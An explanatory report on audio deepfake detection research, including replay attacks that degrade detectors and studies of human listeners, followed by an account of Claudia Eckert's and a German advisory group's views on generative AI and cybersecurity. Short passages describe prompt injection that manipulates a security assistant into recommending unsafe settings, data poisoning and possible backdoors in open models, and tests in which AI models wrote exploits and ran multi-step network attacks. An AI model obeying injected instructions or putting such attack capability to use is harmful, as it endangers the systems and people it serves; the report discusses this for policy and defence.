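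### Replay attacks

In a replay attack, a fraudster plays a fake through a loudspeaker and re-records it. For *Replay Attacks Against Audio Deepfake Detection*, Müller, Kawa and colleagues (2025) re-recorded speech this way with 109 combinations of loudspeaker and microphone. The resulting dataset, ReplayDF, contains 132.5 hours of genuine and fake speech in six languages.

All six open detectors that the team tested performed worse after replay. The team retrained the strongest architecture on five other datasets, and the best of these versions had an EER of 4.7 percent on the original files and 18.2 percent after replay. Almost all of the additional errors were missed fakes, the opposite of the pattern in Proteus. Adding noise alone to the original files made little difference, so replay probably removes or blurs the traces that the detector relies on.

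The researchers also trained a version of the detector with room impulse responses, which record how a room and its equipment change a sound. This reduced the EER after replay to 11.0 percent. But the impulse responses came from ReplayDF, so the detector had been trained on the acoustics used in the test. A bank would not know the acoustics of a fraudster's room, so it would probably see a smaller improvement.

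As an illustration, suppose that a bank screens 100,000 calls, of which 100 are fakes made with XTTS v2, one of the four speech systems in ReplayDF. The table applies the detection rates that Müller and colleagues measured, and assumes that only the fraudsters replay their audio:

| | Original detector, no replay | Original detector, replay | Retrained detector, replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fakes caught | 100 | about 59 | about 74 |
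| Fakes missed | 0 | about 41 | about 26 |
| False alarms | about 1,700 | about 1,700 | about 100 |

The original detector wrongly flags 1.7 percent of the 99,900 genuine calls. Only about one alarm in 18 concerns a fake before the replay, and one in 30 with replay. The bank's staff therefore have to check many honest customers and still miss two fifths of the fraudsters. In this example, retraining helps most by reducing the false alarms, although the experiment left out the phone networks that real calls would pass through.

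Fraunhofer SIT's detector has a similar weakness. Schäfer, Choi and Steinebach (2025), in *Audio Deepfake Detection Under Post-Processing Attack*, added simulated room acoustics to In-the-Wild, and the EER rose from 0.73 to 4.37 percent. Retraining their two detectors improved overall performance by only 0.22 and 0.33 percentage points. An EER of 4.37 percent is still much lower than the ReplayDF figures, but this test used different recordings and did not physically replay them, so the comparison doesn't show which detector would handle a real replay better.

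### Can people hear the difference?

AISEC has also tested human listeners with an online game in which players hear a clip, decide whether it is genuine, and then learn the answer. *Human Perception of Audio Deepfakes* (Müller, Pizzi and Williams, 2021) covers 14,912 rounds played by 472 people, with fakes from 13 speech systems. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, May 2026) covers 35,532 judgments by 1,768 people, with 138 systems.

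| | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on fakes | 72.9% | 71.2% |
| Accuracy on genuine speech | 72.7% | 64.1% |

Players became worse at telling fake clips from genuine ones between 2021 and 2026. In 2021 they called 72.9 percent of the fakes and 27.3 percent of the genuine clips fake, a difference of 45.6 percentage points. By 2026 the difference had shrunk to 35.3 points. Müller and Choong conclude that people increasingly distrust real speech but have not become worse at hearing the flaws in fakes. If players had only become more suspicious, however, they would also have called more of the fakes fake, and that share fell slightly.

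The clips had also changed. In 2021, all the genuine speech came from ASVspoof 2019. In 2026, it came from In-the-Wild, the newer ASVspoof 5 and LJSpeech, a collection of recordings by a single speaker. In-the-Wild includes speeches and podcasts of varying quality, so a player might mistake a noisy old speech for a fake without having lost trust in recordings generally.

LJSpeech creates another problem, because developers have trained many text-to-speech systems on it. The system labels in *Human Audio Deepfake Perception 2026*, the data that Müller and Choong released, show that several of these systems supplied fakes for the game. Players could hear the same voice in both genuine and fake clips. A player who had just learned that a clip in this voice was fake had good reason to distrust the next one. The data also give the source of each genuine clip, so other researchers can check whether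 the errors are concentrated in LJSpeech clips.

The players volunteered in both years, and people who seek out a game about deepfakes may be more suspicious than the public. They also had less practice in 2026, averaging 20 rounds each compared with 32 in 2021, partly because the later study required only five rounds instead of ten. In 2026, accuracy was 67.0 percent in the first five rounds and 71.0 percent among those who had played more than 15. Less practice may therefore explain part of the overall decline, but not why accuracy fell so much more for genuine speech.

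Other evidence is mixed. In *Human perception of audio deepfakes*, San Segundo, López-Jareño and colleagues (2025) tested 54 native listeners with Spanish and Japanese clips and measured 59.1 percent accuracy. Müller and Choong acknowledge that those listeners tended to take clips for real. Trust in genuine speech may well be eroding, but researchers would have to play the same genuine clips to comparable listeners in different years to show it.

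The differences between speech systems within the 2026 study are more reliable because they don't depend on the earlier clips. Players recognized 76.8 percent of fakes from a modern family of systems called flow matching, but only 61.3 percent of those from commercial services such as Resemble AI. Fakes from systems that generate speech piece by piece, much as a chatbot generates text, were also difficult to detect, and players recognized 65.9 percent of them.

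The in-house detector tested alongside the participants in 2026 was right 94.5 percent of the time. Müller and Choong compare this with 95.5 percent in 2021 and describe machine performance as stable. But the detector that reached about 95 percent in the 2021 study could use silences in the recordings as a shortcut. Once Müller and colleagues removed the silences, their detector did about as well as the human players. The 2026 detector was trained partly on public data, which was also the source of most of the fakes in the game, so it may already have been trained on fakes from some of the same speech systems.

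## Eckert's positions on AI, cybersecurity and German digital policy

Eckert's most detailed public text on AI policy is *Generative Künstliche Intelligenz und ihre Auswirkungen auf die Cybersicherheit*, a paper for policymakers from June 2025, shortly before she became president of acatech. It comes from the research group that advises Germany's National Cyber Security Council, the Wissenschaftliche Arbeitsgruppe Nationaler Cyber-Sicherheitsrat (2025). Eckert is the lead author, but the recommendations are those of the whole seven-member group.

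### The argument of the June 2025 paper

The group says generative AI makes deception easier, because criminals can use public information about their victims to produce deepfakes and run phishing campaigns, which trick people into clicking a link or revealing a password. It also lets people with little expertise produce malicious code, including code that keeps changing its form to get past virus scanners, and helps attackers find weaknesses in software. The group expected new kinds of attack, perhaps by teams of AI agents that divide up reconnaissance, analysis and the attack itself.

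Defenders can use the same abilities. A model can search log files for unusual behaviour, check whether a newly reported vulnerability affects a company's products, and suggest safer code to programmers. In future it might also predict attacks, although the group wrote that nobody was using AI this way yet. The group thinks such defences could, in the medium to long term, make attacks cost more than they earn and so destroy the attackers' business model.

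The group gives no figures for this, and AI also lowers the attackers' costs. If a campaign costs €10,000 and a success brings in €50,000, the attacker loses money when fewer than one campaign in five succeeds. If AI cuts the cost to €1,000, defenders have to push the success rate below one in fifty to make the attacks unprofitable.

Using generative AI also creates new weaknesses. Employees may type company secrets into a chatbot or copy faulty code from it. In a prompt injection, an attacker inserts instructions into the text that a model reads. A security assistant is a particularly valuable target because an attacker could manipulate it into recommending unsafe settings, and its scan results show where a system is weak. The group says it will leave out deliberate manipulation of AI because researchers have worked on it for a long time, but then lists prompt injection and data poisoning.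 That research hasn't solved the problem, as the successful attacks on AISEC's own alarm models showed.

The group concludes that AI will help defenders only if it is trustworthy. It also considers large general-purpose models a poor basis for lasting benefits to German companies, because they are expensive to train and out of date within months. It would rather see smaller models with specialist knowledge from industry and public administration. Its five recommendations are:

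| Subject | What the group recommends |
|---|---|
| Research | Develop economical, controllable models for particular industries and authorities, and study how language models work internally |
| Security tools | Develop trustworthy AI assistants for security staff |
| Testing | Develop attack tests, certificates and formal proofs for AI systems |
| Operation | Build secure environments on existing clouds for adapting and running the powerful models already on the market |
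| Public administration | Run a pilot project as a blueprint for authorities, with a first version within weeks |

The group writes that experts agree with the choice of specialized models, but it doesn't name any. Its members also work in the fields that it wants the state to fund. AISEC, for example, is studying the opportunities and risks of generative AI in AIgenCY, a project funded by the federal research ministry. The advice may still be right, but this is a reason to look for judgements from people with less to gain.

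### How the assessment held up in 2026

Eckert had sounded calmer a few months earlier. She gave a talk as head of AISEC on 29 January 2025, and her slides, *Entwicklungen im Bereich Cybersicherheit* (2025), named ransomware, unauthorized access and phishing as the greatest threats to companies. She listed standard measures against all of them, such as backups, two-factor login and staff training. By June, the working group was writing that generative AI "massively" increases existing risks.

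There is good evidence that AI helps attackers deceive people. Konrad Rieck, a professor of machine learning and security in Berlin, reported at a press briefing on 13 May 2026 that personalized phishing emails had almost tripled the share of people who clicked on a link (Science Media Center Germany, *Wie verändert künstliche Intelligenz Cybersicherheit*, 2026). His team had used open models on its own computers, so keeping the newest models off the market would not remove the threat. But not everyone who clicks goes on to enter personal data.

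The paper's assessment of how well AI finds software vulnerabilities was out of date within a year. In June 2025 the group wrote that AI was demonstrably limited in finding them by static analysis, which examines code without running it. At the May 2026 briefing, Thorsten Holz of the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy said that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos had found about 270 vulnerabilities at Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, which then fixed them.

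Holz and his colleagues had also tested whether models can exploit a vulnerability. In about 900 tasks, a model was given a program and an input that made it crash, and had to write an exploit that runs the attacker's own code. Without human help, Mythos succeeded in about 160 tasks (roughly 18 percent) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in about 120 (roughly 13 percent). Exploiting the hardest targets, the Chrome browser and the Linux kernel, can take a person days or weeks. Switching on protective mechanisms in the target lowered the success rate, but not to zero. According to Holz, older models could not exploit any of these vulnerabilities. Despite its strong language, the 2025 paper seems to have underestimated how quickly this ability would grow. The Max Planck Society's *Claude Mythos, ChatGPT-5.5 and cybersecurity* (2026) also reports that the two companies ran the tests on their own models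 at the researchers' request. Holz's team saw and analysed the results but had no direct access to the models.

There is also some evidence for the autonomous attacks the group had expected. A lobbying letter in the Bundestag's register, *Europäische KI-Cybersouveränität* (2026), cites tests by the British AI Security Institute in which Mythos carried out multi-step attacks on company networks by itself. The letter is a second-hand source, and its senders wanted politicians to act.

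These abilities undermine the working group's assumption that attackers' AI tools build on publicly known vulnerabilities. The group had argued that a company could therefore block large classes of automated attacks by finding and fixing these vulnerabilities quickly. Fixing known flaws is still worthwhile, but it doesn't stop an attacker whose model finds a new one.

Rieck is less worried about this than the group. He argues that the flaws were already in the software and that each one found is potentially one fewer. He thinks attackers have an advantage for now, though not a huge one, and that systems will probably be safer after a wave of new discoveries. The group has a similar long-term hope. That outcome depends on defenders fixing flaws before attackers exploit them, which is hardest for small firms. Holz questioned whether these firms have the expertise and money to use the best models.

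Holz and Rieck disagree more clearly with the group about who should pay. The group wants the state to invest urgently in AI security tools. Holz said that the state was probably the wrong party to cover the extra cost of secure software, and that it should regulate while manufacturers pay. Rieck compared manufacturers to a bus company with unsafe buses, which nobody would expect the state to repair. However, public money is easier to justify for research than for a manufacturer's routine security, because many firms can use the results of research and no single firm has much reason to pay for them.

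### Trustworthy AI

The group calls AI trustworthy if it is robust, privacy-preserving, transparent, non-discriminatory and traceable, meaning that people can follow how it reached a result. The group writes that without these properties, supposed opportunities turn into additional risks.

Taken literally, this rules out every current language model, and companies would have to wait a long time for a fully robust one. Fraunhofer AISEC's *GenAI* page, which presents the same argument to companies, also mentions studies in which targeted attacks on leading models succeeded in up to 100 percent of cases.

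The five properties can also conflict. Suppose a city uses a model to sort applications for housing benefit and wants to know whether it disadvantages foreigners. To check, the city needs the applicants' nationalities, which it might otherwise withhold from the system for privacy reasons. Differential privacy can make matters worse, since the noise it adds reduces accuracy most for small groups. The working group doesn't rank the properties, so the city can't use its definition to decide how much privacy to give up for a better check on discrimination.

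The definition is more useful as a list of things to measure for a particular purpose. For example, the city could set a maximum difference in error rates between groups and limit what the model may reveal about any applicant. The group's recommendation on tests and certificates would help with this, but the formal proofs it hopes for are further off. In 2022, exact verification was feasible only for networks far smaller than a language model, and the group names scaling as a main difficulty.

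### Digital sovereignty and the stronger foreign model

The working group doesn't formally define digital sovereignty. It uses the term for control over how an organization adapts and runs its AI, and for less dependence on a few large suppliers. In practice, this means being able to choose, check and run the technology. The group also wants authorities to use commercial models and standard clouds, so sovereignty in this sense doesn't require everything to be German.

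A German authority that wanted to search its own software for vulnerabilities in May 2026 would have faced a hard choice. The table compares three models from Holz's test:

| Model | Exploits written | Can the authority run it itself? | What can it inspect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos (US) | About 160 | No | Only the answers |
| GLM (China) | Some, but fewer than Mythos | Yes | The parameters, not the training data |
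| Mistral (France) | None | Yes | The parameters, not the training data |

With Mythos, the authority would have to show its code and weaknesses to a foreign company that could withdraw access at any time. Anthropic had not released the model to the public, and Holz said the BSI's president was calling for broader access. With Mistral, the authority would keep control but might miss flaws that an attacker with a better model could find. But the test measured only exploits, so Mistral could still be useful for other work.

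By running GLM on its own computers, the authority could keep all its data there, but it couldn't rule out a backdoor from poisoned training data. The working group had a similar concern about the Chinese model DeepSeek. It criticized the model's undisclosed training data and censorship but suggested that Europe might copy the technical approach.

The group is less careful about European models. It defines open-source models as those with public code, training data, architecture and parameters, but gives Mistral 7B as an example of a truly open one. Mistral AI published the model's parameters but not its training data, so by the group's definition it is only an "open weights" model.

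Which model an authority should use depends on the task. To summarize letters that contain personal data, it can run a weaker model on its own computers and lose little. To find vulnerabilities, it needs the strongest model available, at least for code that is already public. It can reserve its secret code for a model it runs itself.

This also limits the group's argument that the leading companies' head start is short-lived. Holz expected open models to match Mythos within six months to a year. But the leading companies improve their models in the meantime, and in security even a few months' delay gives attackers an opening. The group has independent support on specialized uses. In *Kooperation der Bundesregierung mit Nvidia und europäische KI-Souveränität*, a commentary on the German government's deal with the chipmaker Nvidia, Glauner, Ommer and colleagues (2026) also argue that Europe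 has its best chance of catching up in specific applications. They consider the deal sensible, but no substitute for sovereignty in hardware and software.

Using standard clouds is more controversial. In the Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *Mit mehr Abhängigkeit digital souverän werden* (2026), the digital rights campaigner Markus Beckedahl criticizes plans for Germany's intelligence services to use Google's cloud software and accuses the government of seeking independence through more dependence. To address such concerns, the working group proposes technical protection that verifiably keeps sensitive data out of unauthorized hands. This can protect secrets, but it can't stop a supplier from ending the service or raising the price, so a public authority that uses a foreign cloud also needs a tested way to move to another one.

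Moving to another cloud doesn't help when only a few companies have the necessary model. In May 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI decided who could use their strongest models for finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The group gives no evidence that the smaller specialist models it recommends could replace those models.

### Statements as president of acatech

As acatech president, Eckert has spoken mostly about innovation. In *Innovation policy*, an essay for the magazine *VDE dialog* dated 1 January 2026, she welcomed the government's High-Tech Agenda, for which the research ministry has set aside €18 billion from 2025 to 2029. She argued that politics does not create innovation, and that the state should provide computing capacity and easier access to data, and use public funding to attract private investment. Companies already account for more than two thirds of German spending on research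 and development.

She also wrote that intensive research into key technologies "always pays off" in the long term, a claim that can't be disproved because it sets no time limit. She was more selective in February 2026, when she told the Bavarian Academy of Sciences and Humanities that Germany's innovation system is too rigid. After three years of funding, she said, a project typically reaches technology readiness level 4 out of 9, meaning roughly that it works in the laboratory. She wants programmes that start and evaluate faster, and that stop sooner when something doesn't work.

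That suits software better than nuclear fusion, which Eckert herself expects to take 30 or 40 years to develop. A funder who demanded quick results would cancel fusion research early. Intermediate goals could solve this, and in her January essay she expected long projects to produce marketable results along the way.

Her emphasis on regulation has changed. In the January 2025 slides, she called regulatory requirements good guard rails because they enforce minimum standards of protection. A year later, as acatech president, she said politicians must reduce regulatory hurdles. The two views are compatible, since the first was about cybersecurity law and the second about innovation. But she didn't say which rules on AI, if any, should be removed. Neither the essay nor the interview mentions the EU's AI Act. The working group had accepted the Act in June 2025 and wanted developers to build its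 requirements into new systems from the start.

In the interview, Eckert also said that Germany is underprepared for attacks on critical infrastructure such as energy and hospitals. These systems have to stay connected to work, so she wants more investment in resilience, including backup communication networks and spare IT systems. Holz sounded less worried in May, when he gave German cybersecurity a "two minus", a fairly good school grade. But he was judging the whole field, and he also called for more investment in security.

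Eckert considers the term "dual use" (technology with both civilian and military uses) outdated because it applies to almost everything in computer science. In February she proposed special centres for defence-related research and said she did not want to restrict academic freedom. By August she was calling for clear rules for professors and universities in sensitive fields such as drone research, according to *Kanzlerberaterin will höhere Sicherheitsstandards in der Forschung* (2026), a news report that describes her as Chancellor Friedrich Merz's innovation adviser. The August proposal appears to go further, since rules for universities would also affect researchers outside the special centres.

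Eckert works on AI strategy largely through committees, which makes her own view harder to identify. She has chaired meetings of Plattform Lernende Systeme's steering committee with the research minister, Dorothee Bär. At one meeting, the committee identified measurable targets and coordination between ministries as the key factors for the High-Tech Agenda. At another, on 22 June 2026, it discussed the government's AI roadmap (Plattform Lernende Systeme, 2026).

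In November 2026, the digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, presented a plan to make Germany an "AI nation" by 2030, with goals, indicators and measures that the ministries had agreed on. The plan is nominally close to what the committee had asked for. The Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *Mehr Bericht als echte Strategie* (2026) calls it more of a report than a real strategy and notes that 2030 is a year after the current parliamentary term ends. The present government will therefore not have to answer for the final result.

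None of these texts by Eckert or the working group discusses advanced AI escaping human control. The working group calls for controllable AI, meaning models that organizations can check, correct and run securely. It also warns about autonomous agents, but only those used by human attackers. A progress report by Plattform Lernende Systeme for 2024 and 2025 includes an explainer on artificial general intelligence, AI that could match people at most intellectual tasks. Eckert wrote a foreword to the report, but the platform produced the explainer.
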